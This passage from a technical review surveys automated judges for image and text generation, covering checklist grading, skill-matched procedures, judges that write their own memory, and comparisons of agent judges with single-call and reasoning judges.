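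Checking the prompt and the image separately helps show whether the prompt writer or the image generator caused a failure. On imitation tasks, when GPT-5.2 had detailed instructions on prompt writing, its prompts included 64.6% of the requirements. Images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image met 79.2% of them, and images from the older SDXL met 37.9%. Both generators received the same prompts, so the gap comes from the generators. SDXL reads at most 77 tokens, so it may have missed the end of some long prompts.

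### The café banner

One constrained task is to make a banner for a café's website in the style of a 1950s advertisement. The coffee cup must be red, the banner can use only red and cream, and the words "Fresh Coffee" must be in the centre. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompt and Flux.1 Pro made the image. The result was a warm, full-colour scene that looked like a film still rather than a banner.

AtelierJudge gave the image 4 for composition, 4 for colour and lighting, 3 for mood and 3 for freedom from defects. It took marks off for waxy skin and unnatural steam, but left violations of the layout and colour rules to the checklist. *AtelierEval* doesn't report a checklist score for this image, but describes it as failing the requirements. A single overall mark would have hidden that the image is pleasant to look at but useless as a banner.

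This kind of split is common on constrained tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompts from minimal instructions, Flux.1 Pro's images averaged 3.63 for quality but met only 39.4% of the requirements. On open-ended tasks, the same two models averaged 4.33 and met 91.4%. The café picture's average of 3.5 is therefore typical for its category.

The two kinds of score still overlap. The picture got only 3 for mood partly because it missed the advertisement style, which the brief also required. The published checklists for two other tasks include an item on visual style, and if the café checklist does too, the same mistake counted twice.

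### What the checklist results show

To test the checklist half, one expert labelled the requirements for 360 submissions, one per task, and a second expert reviewed the labels.

| Judge | Prompt accuracy | Image accuracy | Overall accuracy | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6% | 93.4% | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8% | 90.7% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.6% | 91.8% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
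| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 86.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

All four models checked prompts almost equally well, so the choice of model matters mostly for images. *AtelierEval* states that image accuracy exceeded 90%, but Claude's did not.

With an accuracy of 93.4% per item, many checklists will contain at least one error. One task, a four-panel comic strip, has 21 checklist items for the image. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would get all 21 right only about 24% of the time, compared with 66% for a six-item checklist. This accuracy is good enough to estimate what share of the requirements an image meets, but not to certify that it meets all of them.

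The method is zero-shot question answering, meaning the model gets no worked examples. It receives the image and the whole checklist in one call and returns a 1 or a 0 for each item. The model is told to consider each item independently and to return 0 unless the image clearly meets the requirement, which may counter the tendency to answer "yes". This is close to TIFA, but experts write the questions, which avoids garbled ones.

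*AtelierEval* reports no checklist results without the skill structure. It compares its quality ratings with those of a single-call judge, but for the checklist it compares only four models in the same set-up, and its ablations cover only the quality ratings. Putting the checklist and the quality rubric into one call would test whether accuracy falls. Without that comparison, the 95.5% accuracy shows that current models can answer experts' questions about prompts and images, but not that separate skills help them do so.

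### Is AtelierJudge an agent judge?

Whether splitting a judgement into separate skills counts as agent-as-a-judge evaluation depends on how much the checks have to influence each other. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one real check, such as gathering evidence, testing a specific claim or reconsidering a judgement in light of another check's findings. The judge must then use the result in a later step or in the verdict. Under its criteria, independent checks qualify if each tests something specific and a later step combines the results. Averaging several overall scores doesn't qualify, nor does asking for a mark on one more general dimension.

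AtelierJudge's checklist barely meets this definition, because a single call answers all the items. The four quality marks would not meet it on their own, although looking up graded cases first arguably adds a step that qualifies. But a definition this broad also seems to include TIFA, and DSG fits it even better than TIFA does because some of DSG's questions depend on earlier answers.

AtelierJudge's grading skills run in parallel, share no state and never use each other's results. Only the safety screen can change what happens next. In the experiments, it flagged no images and only two of 7,200 prompts, both of which turned out to be harmless. In practice, AtelierJudge is a fixed workflow of several single-call judges.

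Because the skills are independent, an error in one can't spread to the others. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that errors did spread through their judge's stored verdicts. The drawback is that AtelierJudge, like the fixed scorers, can't recheck uncertain results.

### Fixed routes and retrieved skills

AtelierJudge chooses its skills by a fixed rule, using the category label that comes with each task. This is easy to audit, but the rule doesn't cover requests that fit two categories or none. The alternative is for the judge to retrieve skills from a library to suit each case. Evidence for this approach is scarce in 2026. The closest examples grade text, and there seems to be no image judge of this kind yet.

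*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to splitting a judgement into separate skills. Its judge has a written procedure and a set of resources, including rubrics, reference answers, checklists, code checkers and rules for resolving conflicting evidence. The judge reads the procedure, then opens or runs the resources that suit the case. For a maths problem it might open the answer key and run code, while for a request with strict formatting it might open a checklist. It records an observation and an assessment for each criterion, and a fixed rule turns this record into a score or a choice between answers.

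Chen and colleagues report that this approach beats ordinary judges on several benchmarks, and they credit how the judge selects and combines evidence, not just the extra context or tools. However, the judge retrieves resources within one large skill rather than choosing among separate skills.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues against retrieving skills by similarity. Two requests can use similar words but need different priorities, so the closest match may give the judge the wrong advice. The paper's method, Eval-Skill, keeps one skill for each domain, such as safety or maths. A strong model uses 100 cases with known answers to draft several grading workflows, keeps those that work best on the same cases, and adds more specific principles. The judge then receives the finished skill as part of its instructions.

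On RewardBench 2, where a judge has to pick the best of several answers, Eval-Skill raised Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3% to 86.8%. A simpler skill for each domain, made without searching over workflows, brought DeepSeek to 84.9%. The judge still makes only one call per case, so a skill can help a great deal without an agent. The labelled cases also gave the judge with skills information that the plain judge lacked.

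Retrieval can fail even when the skill library is large. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested retrieval with agents that solve tasks, not with judges. Some runs included three skills found by keyword search, and others three irrelevant skills of similar length. The retrieved skills never beat the irrelevant ones or improved on having no skills. In a separate test, supplying exactly the right skill made a decisive difference only when the agent lacked the knowledge in it. Judges that retrieve skills need to be compared with judges given irrelevant skills of similar length, because a gain over a judge without skills could come from the longer instructions.

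### A different procedure for each skill

The best evidence for matching the grading procedure to the aspect being graded comes from human graders. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova et al., 2026) defines a skill as something a generator should be able to do, such as counting or drawing text, and gives each of 18 skills a suitable grading procedure. It keeps yes-or-no questions for plain facts, such as whether an image shows three apples.

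They compared procedures on three harder aspects. For each, the same six annotators graded images that three generators had made from 30 prompts. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Aspect | Usual procedure | Alpha | Matched procedure | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual defects | One mark from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | Brush over the defective areas | 0.82 |
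| Text in the image | Yes or no for the whole text | 0.63 | Right or wrong for each word | 0.89 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes, no or unsure | 0.47 | Graded comparison with reference pictures | 0.64 |

For text, annotators marked each expected word as right or wrong and also flagged any gap that contained unwanted text. The score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ N_{\text{correct words}}-N_{\text{gaps with extra text}})}{N_{\text{expected words}}}$$

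Suppose a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the generator misspells the last word. The score is 2/3, or 1/3 if there is also a stray word in the middle. Both signs would fail a yes-or-no question. Much of the improvement may come from allowing partial credit, since a mark from 1 to 5 for the whole text already reached an alpha of 0.81.

For landmarks and styles, the clearest gain from reference pictures was a drop in people's "unsure" answers from 63% to 2.5%. The rise in alpha is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

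The result for defects, though the most striking, needs some care because the brush score is the share of pixels that an annotator marked. Eldesokey and colleagues also counted extreme disagreements, where two annotators differed by at least 40% of the scale, and these fell from 62.2% of images to none. But in a later comparison of four generators, average scores for freedom from defects ranged only from 0.995 to 0.998, so defects covered less than 1% of the picture on average. Two people could hardly ever differ by 40% on such a scale. Better agreement on a defect's area also doesn't make area a good measure of how bad the defect is, since a sixth finger covers few pixels but can ruin a portrait.

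Eldesokey and colleagues then automated the procedures with Molmo2-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and ChatGPT-5. Separate agents answered the yes-or-no questions, compared images with references and rated beauty. A specialised detector marked defects because the language models couldn't use a brush.

Most factual skills correlated moderately to strongly with human scores, although the models had trouble with counting and with scenes containing several objects. Qwen-3.5-9B did about as well as the much larger ChatGPT-5. Scores for beauty and for camera properties, such as whether a picture is a close-up, agreed poorly with human scores. The defect detector also agreed poorly, probably because its training images came from older generators. Grading text word by word reached only moderate agreement with people, even though people who used the same procedure agreed closely with each other.

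Eldesokey and colleagues tested people with both the usual and the matched procedures but reported model results only for the matched ones, so the models again lack a baseline. The study supports matched procedures for human grading, but their benefit for automatic judges is still unproven.

### What can go wrong when a judge splits the work

Splitting a judgement doesn't reliably improve accuracy. You et al. report results for Multi-Agent Verification, a text judge that gives each verifier one aspect to check and adds up their approvals. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 82.9% on RewardBench, an older test of choosing the better of two answers. Yue et al. got 82.4% from the same model with a plain single call. The split judge did better on difficult chat questions (80.2% against 64.6%) but worse on ordinary ones (78.5% against 94.4%). This comparison is only rough, because the two teams ran their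 tests separately and on slightly different sets of cases.

A split judge can also miss things that no skill covers. The hotel brief asks for warm golden light and dramatic depth, but its six-item image checklist mentions neither. The quality ratings may catch a dull, flat picture here, but imitation tasks have no image-quality ratings. The target in one imitation task shows a cloud on a glass pedestal. *AtelierEval* lists forgetting the pedestal as a typical novice mistake, yet none of the 15 items in the prompt checklist mentions it.

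The opposite problem is double counting. The comic strip's checklist has separate items for whether there are four panels, whether the layout is a standard row of four, and whether there are exactly four equal panels in a row. A comic without its last panel fails all three, as well as the items on that panel's action and caption. With at least five failures out of 21, it scores at most 0.76. A comic with a forbidden speech bubble fails one item and scores 0.95, although a client might reject both.

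*GIM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning across several domains, tries to prevent this by requiring each rubric item to test one aspect and not depend on the others. This is hard when one object carries several requirements. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading toolkit, judges each criterion in a separate call so that one judgement doesn't affect the next. For the comic, this would replace one image call with 21, and the items would still overlap. Broader marks can overlap too. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, combines ten marks into a score out of 100. Two of them are for legal grounding and doctrinal knowledge, so an answer that misreads a statute could lose points under both.

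Splitting a judgement also means deciding how much each part counts. Eldesokey and colleagues convert all 18 skill scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and take the plain average. Google's Nano Banana comes first with 0.908, ahead of Wan-2.5-preview with 0.895. Without the language complexity skill, which covers things like negation, Wan would lead by 0.904 to 0.903. The same score can also mean different things for different skills. A score of 0.99 for defects means that 1% of the pixels are bad, while 0.99 for text means that nearly every word is right. AtelierJudge avoids part of this problem by keeping quality and requirements separate, but it still gives every checklist item equal weight.

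The most serious risk is a bad checklist, because every later step depends on it. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, treats the same model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. A judge could answer every question on its checklist correctly and still miss what the client cared about. AtelierJudge's 95.5% accuracy doesn't measure such omissions, because the experts labelled only the items already on the list.

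In tests on text, Yue and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote a new rubric for each request and then graded with it. In a sample of the failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. One cause was that Qwen3-8B wrote the rubric before seeing the answers, so it couldn't know which differences between them would matter.

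When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics, Qwen3-8B's average rose back to 57.0%, but the effect varied by domain. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on requests with precise instructions and fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on safety. Checklists seem to work best when the request already states what to check, so they would probably suit AtelierJudge's constrained tasks better than its open-ended ones, where the experts first had to decide what the brief required.

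## Memory that the judge writes for itself

AtelierJudge looks up similar cases that people have already graded, but such cases cost money to collect, and a new kind of task may have none. Some judges therefore keep a self-written memory, which consists of notes or past verdicts that they produce and reuse. Such a judge could in principle improve with use, but it gets no feedback on which verdicts were wrong. It needs another signal of possible errors, and the usual one is inconsistency in its own judgments.

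### Learning While Evaluating, step by step

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, built Learning While Evaluating (LWE) for comparisons. Each case has a picture, a question about it and two written answers, and the judge has to pick the better answer. The memory is a single text, a general instruction for judging. It starts as little more than a request for criteria and steps that suit the case. One model then does everything:

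1. It reads the general instruction and the new case, and writes a prompt for judging that case.
2. It follows the prompt and picks an answer.
3. It criticises its decision. It gives the reasoning a mark from 1 to 5, states whether it is sure, and writes one to three tips for future prompts.
4. After every four cases, it revises the general instruction in light of the criticisms.

With *M* for the general instruction and *x* for the case, the loop is

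$$P_t=\text{write}(M,x_t),\qquad y_t=\text{judge}(P_t,x_t),\qquad f_t=\text{criticise}(M,P_t,x_t,y_t)$$

$$M\leftarrow\text{revise}(M,\,f_{t-3},\dots,f_t)\quad\text{after every fourth case}$$

Revising after every case cost more and wasn't reliably better. Batches of eight cases made the input too long and the revisions unstable. Once the instruction passes 10,000 characters, the model shortens it to about half its length.

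One case asks for a detailed description of a picture of friends on a couch. The two answers are almost identical, but answer A also mentions snacks on the table. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 chose A for its extra detail. With a prompt that LWE wrote, it chose B, the correct answer, presumably because the picture shows no snacks. Revisions to the general instruction can add rules that help with such cases. For example, one revision added a rule to penalise overstatements as well as omissions.

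Running all four steps on every case takes a lot of compute, so Jwa and colleagues also made a selective version. The judge first judges each case twice with the plain prompt, swapping the order of the answers. If it picks the same answer both times, it keeps that verdict and adds nothing to the memory. It runs the four steps only on cases where the verdict changed.

### What the notes added

Jwa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on all 1,247 cases of VL-RewardBench and on 1,000 cases from Multimodal RewardBench. "One order" is the share of correct verdicts when the judge sees the answers in a single random order. "Pair accuracy" is the share of cases the judge gets right in both orders. "Cost" is the amount of text read and written, relative to a single call.

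| Method | VL-RewardBench, one order | VL-RewardBench, pair accuracy | Multimodal RewardBench, one order | Multimodal RewardBench, pair accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.629 | 0.529 | 0.808 | 0.747 | 1.0 |
| Majority of five calls | 0.627 | 0.537 | 0.828 | 0.769 | 5.0 |
| Case-specific prompt, no memory | 0.661 | 0.529 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 2.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 0.698 | 0.629 | 0.811 | 0.764 | 12.9 |
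| LWE, every case | 0.745 | 0.646 | 0.799 | 0.727 | 10.9 |
| LWE, selective | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.836 | 0.808 | 3.9 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet is a general method for learning at test time that retrieves similar past cases and rewrites its notes for every new one, but it doesn't write a separate judging prompt. Selective LWE had higher pair accuracy at less than a third of the cost. About half of selective LWE's cost comes from the two plain calls used to check whether the verdict changes.

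The full version did worse than a single call on Multimodal RewardBench, even though it cost almost eleven times as much. More notes evidently don't always help, especially when the plain judge is already right most of the time.

The gains in pair accuracy look more impressive than they are. A judge gets no credit for a case if its verdict changes with the order of the responses. Selective LWE reopens only these cases, so it can't score below the plain judge. If the judge instead tossed a coin for each of them and kept the result for both orders, it would be right about half the time, and pair accuracy would rise to roughly 0.63 on VL-RewardBench and 0.81 on Multimodal RewardBench. Selective LWE scored 0.648 and 0.808, which is slightly better than the coin on the first benchmark and about the same on the second.

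Accuracy in one order is better evidence that the notes help. In one run, selective LWE got 189 of the 248 reopened cases right on VL-RewardBench, while the plain judge got 125. On Multimodal RewardBench, it got 92 of 137 right, compared with 62. Both results are clearly better than guessing. Part of the improvement comes from the case-specific prompts, which beat the plain judge even without memory, but selective LWE did better still.

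The method also helped two other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pair accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.696 to 0.744, at 3.2 times the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.327 to 0.648, at 15.2 times the cost because the plain judge was inconsistent on more than half the cases. The plain Claude judge's accuracy in one order was only 0.473, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so some of its verdicts were probably in a format the scoring code couldn't read. A better prompt could fix that without improving the model's judgement. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B often failed to write usable prompts once the general instruction began to change.

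### A stable verdict can still be wrong

Selective LWE made GPT-4.1 pick the same answer in both orders on 94% of VL-RewardBench cases, but it was right on only 68%. A judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths.

The plain judge gave consistent verdicts on 999 VL-RewardBench cases, but 340 of those verdicts were wrong. On Multimodal RewardBench, 117 of its 863 consistent verdicts were wrong. The selective version never revisits these cases, so even if it judged every inconsistent case correctly, its pair accuracy would reach only about 0.73 on VL-RewardBench and 0.88 on Multimodal RewardBench.

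Running LWE on the consistent cases would be one way to reach those mistakes. This raised accuracy on those cases from 66.0% to 73.4% on VL-RewardBench, but lowered it from 86.4% to 84.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. Without labels, there is no way to tell whether accuracy is rising or falling.

### The order of the cases

A judge that learns during a test judges case 900 with a different instruction than it used for case 5. If it had seen the cases in another order, it would have written different notes and might have reached different verdicts.

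Jwa and colleagues ran each benchmark in three random orders and consider the results robust. That is fair for selective LWE with GPT-4.1, whose pair accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged only from 0.642 to 0.653. The full version ranged from 0.610 to 0.677, and that spread is larger than many of the gains papers report. With Claude, even the selective version ranged from 0.736 to 0.795 on Multimodal RewardBench.

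The totals can also hide changes in individual verdicts. The full version had a pair accuracy of 0.727 in all three runs on Multimodal RewardBench, but it may have got different cases wrong each time, which would matter to anyone who wants to know why a particular answer lost.

Two laboratories can therefore use the same model and the same starting instruction and still get different results. To repeat a result, they would also need to use the same case order and batch size. A simpler solution is to let the judge learn on one set of cases, then freeze its notes before the comparison. The judge can no longer learn during the test, but it grades every system with the same notes.

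### Disagreement between languages

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, look for inconsistency between languages instead of between orders. Their judge, SEMJ, decides whether a proposed answer is correct. In one item, it had to decide whether "The caller waited on the line" is a plausible effect of a secretary putting the caller on hold. It rejected this answer in Chinese but accepted it in Turkish. After reading its earlier verdicts and reasons, it correctly accepted the Chinese version too.

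The judge translates the item itself and judges each version separately. It then calculates the share of language pairs with the same verdict:

$$a=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[y_i=y_j]$$

Four versions make six pairs. If three verdicts are "correct" and one is "incorrect", only three pairs agree, so *a* is 0.5. The judge tries again whenever *a* is below 0.8, so one differing verdict out of four is enough to make it try again. It stops after at most three rounds.

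Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, improved from 58.6% to 63.4% accuracy on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 67.0% to 72.9% on Wino-X, which tests what a pronoun refers to. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the model to reconsider in one language raised accuracy to 60.7% on XCOPA and 68.8% on Wino-X, so part of the gain comes from reconsidering the answer. GPT-4.1 improved from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA.

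A majority vote across languages scored only 49.0% on XCOPA, which suggests that the reasons are more useful than the votes. Fu and Lu found that successful corrections tended to follow specific reasons, such as an explanation of how one event causes another.

Reconsidering also introduced some errors. Where the languages moderately disagreed, the first new round changed 18.1% of verdicts and corrected 11.9%. If both figures are shares of all the cases in that group, about a third of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When Fu and Lu allowed up to five rounds, agreement between languages kept rising, but accuracy peaked at three rounds and then fell.

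SEMJ's memory lasts for only one case, so the judge carries neither mistakes nor useful lessons over to the next.

### When a judge's scores fill the memory

In LWE, the same model makes the decision, criticises it and revises the instruction. If the model favours long answers, the bias that led it to a wrong verdict may also lead it to approve that verdict. The bias could then become a rule in the tips. The LWE results don't measure how often this self-confirmation happens.

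*ManimAgent* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that faces the same risk. It makes short teaching animations from scientific papers by writing code for Manim, an animation library. GPT-5.5 looks at four frames from each scene and scores them from 0 to 100 for logical flow, layout and accuracy. A scene that averages at least 85 enters the memory as an example to follow. If a revision raises the score by at least 5 points, the mistake it fixed enters the memory as something to avoid. For each new scene, the agent retrieves two examples and three mistakes.

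A bias in the judge's scores can therefore shape future animations, which the judge may then score highly because of the same bias. Jiang and colleagues recognised this and based their main results on ratings from people who didn't know which version of the system had made each video.

They also compared the model's scores with human ratings on 37 videos. The Spearman correlation was -0.20, and the model's pass-or-fail decisions matched people's votes only 49% of the time. With so few videos, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.1. The human raters agreed with each other on whether a video was usable about as much as expected by chance (-0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance). The result gives no reason to trust the model's scores as a filter for the memory, but it doesn't prove that the scores were bad, because even a good judge would correlate poorly with ratings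 this noisy.

The memory seems to have helped. People judged 62.0% of first attempts usable when the memory was empty and 84.9% when it held 200 entries. Shuffling the entries so they no longer matched the task gave 69.6%, which suggests that they helped mainly because they were relevant. However, retrieving from public Manim documentation and code did nearly as well, at 83.3%.

One possible reason the memory works despite its doubtful filter is that some entries don't depend on the scores. When a program crashes and a new version runs, the agent stores the fix, and the successful run confirms that the fix worked. The filter also seems to matter less than the content. Storing every mistake, without requiring a better score after the revision, still gave 81.8%, and using a weaker model as the scorer gave 80.0%. Differences of a few points mean little here, since two versions that retrieved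 no memories scored 62.0% and 68.5%.

Other agents rely on the same kind of filter. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) uses a model's verdict on whether an attempt succeeded to decide every later update to the memory.

### How far a wrong verdict can spread

The effect of a wrong verdict in memory depends on how much the model copies it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with refund, warranty and insurance claims. In one example, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received the request along with three similar past cases that deserved denial. It approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases were correctly marked "deny", and in all six when they were wrongly marked "approve".

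Across 65 close calls, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. When a keyword search chose the past cases from a store, reversing the stored decisions still changed the rate by 25 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the 39-point effect to 22 points. This fits Zhuge and colleagues' suspicion that wrong verdicts in their code judge's memory led to more wrong verdicts.

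Stronger models may be less likely to follow recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues found no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But leaving the decisions out doesn't fully solve the problem. When past cases were shown without decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. A complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water may seem minor next to one about a flat with no water at all. Similarly, a judge that retrieves excellent images might mark an ordinary one too harshly, even without seeing the retrieved images' scores.

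The balance of stored verdicts can also matter. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the examples given to a judge of answers about videos. When most examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 points higher on one benchmark and 20 on another. When most were rejections, there was no matching drop. A lenient judge that stores its own verdicts would collect mostly acceptances, which could make it even more lenient. Ahmad and Ahmed J. recommend balancing the examples and averaging results over several sets. A judge that writes its own memory could balance the verdicts it retrieves, but those verdicts may still be wrong.

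### Could a judge mark by reputation?

A memory can also record how well each generator has done. *TOOLMEM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds such a record to help an agent choose between generators. For images, a model reads human ratings for 200 training prompts and writes notes on what each generator does well or badly.

Given a new prompt, ToolMem predicts the score that a generator's image will get, using only the prompt and its notes, not the image. For "A pair of socks, one is striped, but the other is not", it predicted 3 out of 5 for SDXL-Turbo, based on a note that this generator does poorly with contrasts between similar objects. The human rating was 2.

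Across six generators, the notes reduced the average error in predicted scores from 1.35 points to 0.97. They helped most with the weakest generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the error fell from 1.65 to 0.94. For DALL-E 3 it fell only from 1.01 to 0.93, and showing the model raw past examples worked better, with an error of 0.88. An error of nearly a point is still large on a five-point scale, but a generator's past performance clearly helps somewhat in predicting the score of its next image.

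That could be a problem if the same notes went to a judge that does see the image. Suppose a generator with a record of miscounting correctly draws five birds. A judge that finds the flock hard to count might rely on the record and mark the image down. It might also overlook a real mistake by a generator with a strong record. This is an inference from how ToolMem works, since Xiao and colleagues didn't test a judge with both the notes and the image.

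Studies of text judges make the inference more plausible. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name attached to a text changed how models rated it. In one comparison, Claude's preference score fell from 60% under its own name to 18% under Gemini's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports bias in both directions when labels attributed work to the judge itself or to another model. Since a name alone can change a judge's ratings, a page of notes about past failures might change them more.

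The obvious precaution is to hide the generator's name from the judge and keep the generator's record out of the judge's memory. A separate part of the system could still use the record to choose checks, such as a careful count for a generator that often miscounts, as long as the final mark depended on the result of the count. Xiao and colleagues warn that updates to a generator can make old notes about it misleading, and that a system may reinforce its early biases.

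### Few judges carry experience between cases

A survey of agent judges by You and colleagues distinguishes notes that a judge keeps while working on a case, files that it saves to reopen during later checks, and experience that it reuses on other cases. Most of the judges it covers keep only a short record within a single run. The survey found few that build up reusable experience, although this is a major research topic for agents in general. One of its examples is FACT-AUDIT, which collects cases where a model did badly at fact-checking and uses them to plan further tests. Another is a critic for answers about tables, which adds to its collection of error types after a successful correction.

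## Separating the agent's contribution from extra information and computation

A judge with notes from earlier cases has more information than one that starts fresh, and it has usually made more model calls too. Most of the agent judges above have similar advantages. They may get human-graded examples, a better checklist or a web page that the baseline never sees, and they usually use more computation. When such a judge agrees better with people, the gain could come from the extra information, the extra computation, or the agent's ability to choose what to check and act on the result.

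### Four judges to compare

Four versions of the same judge, all using the same base model, would go a long way towards separating these causes.

| Judge | What it gets | What its score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain call | The item and basic instructions, once | The starting point |
| Repeated calls | The same input, judged independently as often as the agent's budget allows, then a vote or average | Its gain over the plain call is the value of computation |
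| Informed call | The agent's examples, checklist and reference facts, all in one call | Its gain over the plain call is the value of information |
| Full agent | The same information and budget, plus its own procedure | Its gain over the other judges may come from the procedure |

If voting over repeated calls grades as well as the agent, the agent's procedure is no better than voting. If a single call given the same examples or checklist grades as well as the agent, that information explains the gain, and the agent's extra calls are unnecessary.

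An agent that beats both repeated calls and the informed call may still owe its advantage to extra computation and information combined. In an invented example, the plain call is right on 70% of cases, repeated calls on 73%, the informed call on 78% and the agent on 81%. Adding the 3-point gain from repetition and the 8-point gain from information to the plain call's 70% also gives 81%, without any agent. Repeating the informed call until it uses as much computation as the agent would test whether the agent adds anything more.

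An agent's computation should be measured in tokens or money, not calls, because later steps often reread everything that came before. A single call can also use extra computation by reasoning for longer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models decide whether a worked answer was correct, given the reference answer. The models had either 10 tokens for a quick verdict or up to 8,192 for reasoning. Of the 13 models that could do both, eight did better on maths with the quick verdict, and eight did better on general questions with reasoning. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6%. An agent that beats a quick verdict on that task may therefore do no better than a longer single call.

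Retrieved examples are part of the informed call. The retrieval program turns the new case into a vector, finds the closest stored cases and pastes them into the prompt with their human scores. This all happens before the judge starts, so no step depends on what it finds. AtelierJudge's marks agree much better with experts' marks when it gets such cases, and this gain is therefore evidence that better information helps, not that agents do. The same applies to Yue and colleagues' written skills.

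The label "agent" doesn't settle this, because the broad definition from You and colleagues can cover fixed retrieval too.

An agent is needed when the next search depends on the last result, as when one file refers to another. A researcher can still save the evidence the agent found and give it to a single model call. If that call grades the content as well as the agent did, the agent's contribution was finding the evidence rather than evaluating it.

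Few studies include more than two of the four judges. Jwa and colleagues compared their note-taking judge with a vote of five calls. The vote cost more than the selective version of the note-taking judge and did worse. In Zhuge and colleagues' study of code, the single-call judge cost almost as much as the agent, so spending can't explain the gap between them. AJ-Bench adds tools to the same model, which changes the information and the computation at the same time.

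### Five agent judges against three reasoning models

The January 2026 version of the survey by You and colleagues presented agent judges as more robust and easier to verify than single-call judges. The November version includes a table of scores that shows "no uniform agentic advantage". The table compares five agent judges with three reasoning reward models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they judge but use no tools. It covers three benchmarks, and in each one the judge picks the better of two answers.

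| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agent | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agent | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agent | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agent | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Reasoning only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Reasoning only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
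| RM-R1 | Reasoning only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge, a model trained to run code while it judges, scores highest on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it is one point behind RM-R1, or about six of the 620 pairs, which is too small a difference to rank them. The other four agents score below all three reasoning models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Agentic Reward Model's reported 87.6 on RewardBench would place it above the reasoning models and second overall, but its four category scores average 85.1. The other overall scores in the table are plain averages of the category scores, so its second place is doubtful.

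The category scores make it hard to attribute TIR-Judge's lead to running code, and some of that lead probably comes from training. Running code should help most with maths and programming, but on RM-Bench TIR-Judge beats the best reasoning model by 11 points in chat, where there is little code to run, compared with 8 points in maths and 12 in code. On JudgeBench maths, it scores 71.8, below RRM's 83.2.

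Differences in training also make the agents' losses harder to interpret. Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent are procedures built around an ordinary Qwen3-8B, while the three reasoning models were trained specifically as judges. Comparing VerifiAgent with RM-R1 therefore changes both the model and the method. Themis scores close to 50% throughout, about the same as random guessing between two answers, so its results are little evidence about agents in general.

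The scores also come from different sources. Those for TIR-Judge and the three reasoning models are from the original papers, while You and colleagues ran released code to fill in missing scores for the other agents. A rerun can understate a method if the model or settings differ from the original.

Finally, an agent has little to look for in these benchmarks, because the judge sees two finished answers and the deciding fact is often in the text or within the model's knowledge. You et al. note that such tests don't isolate the effects of planning, tools or gathering evidence. Tools did help in AJ-Bench, where the evidence is often outside the record. The survey's table is good evidence against a general advantage for agents, but it can't show how much they help when evidence is missing.

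### Debate or a vote?

In a debate, several judges give verdicts with reasons, read each other's reasons and revise. A vote combines the judges' verdicts without this exchange. If both methods use the same amount of computation, the difference in how well they grade is the value of the discussion.

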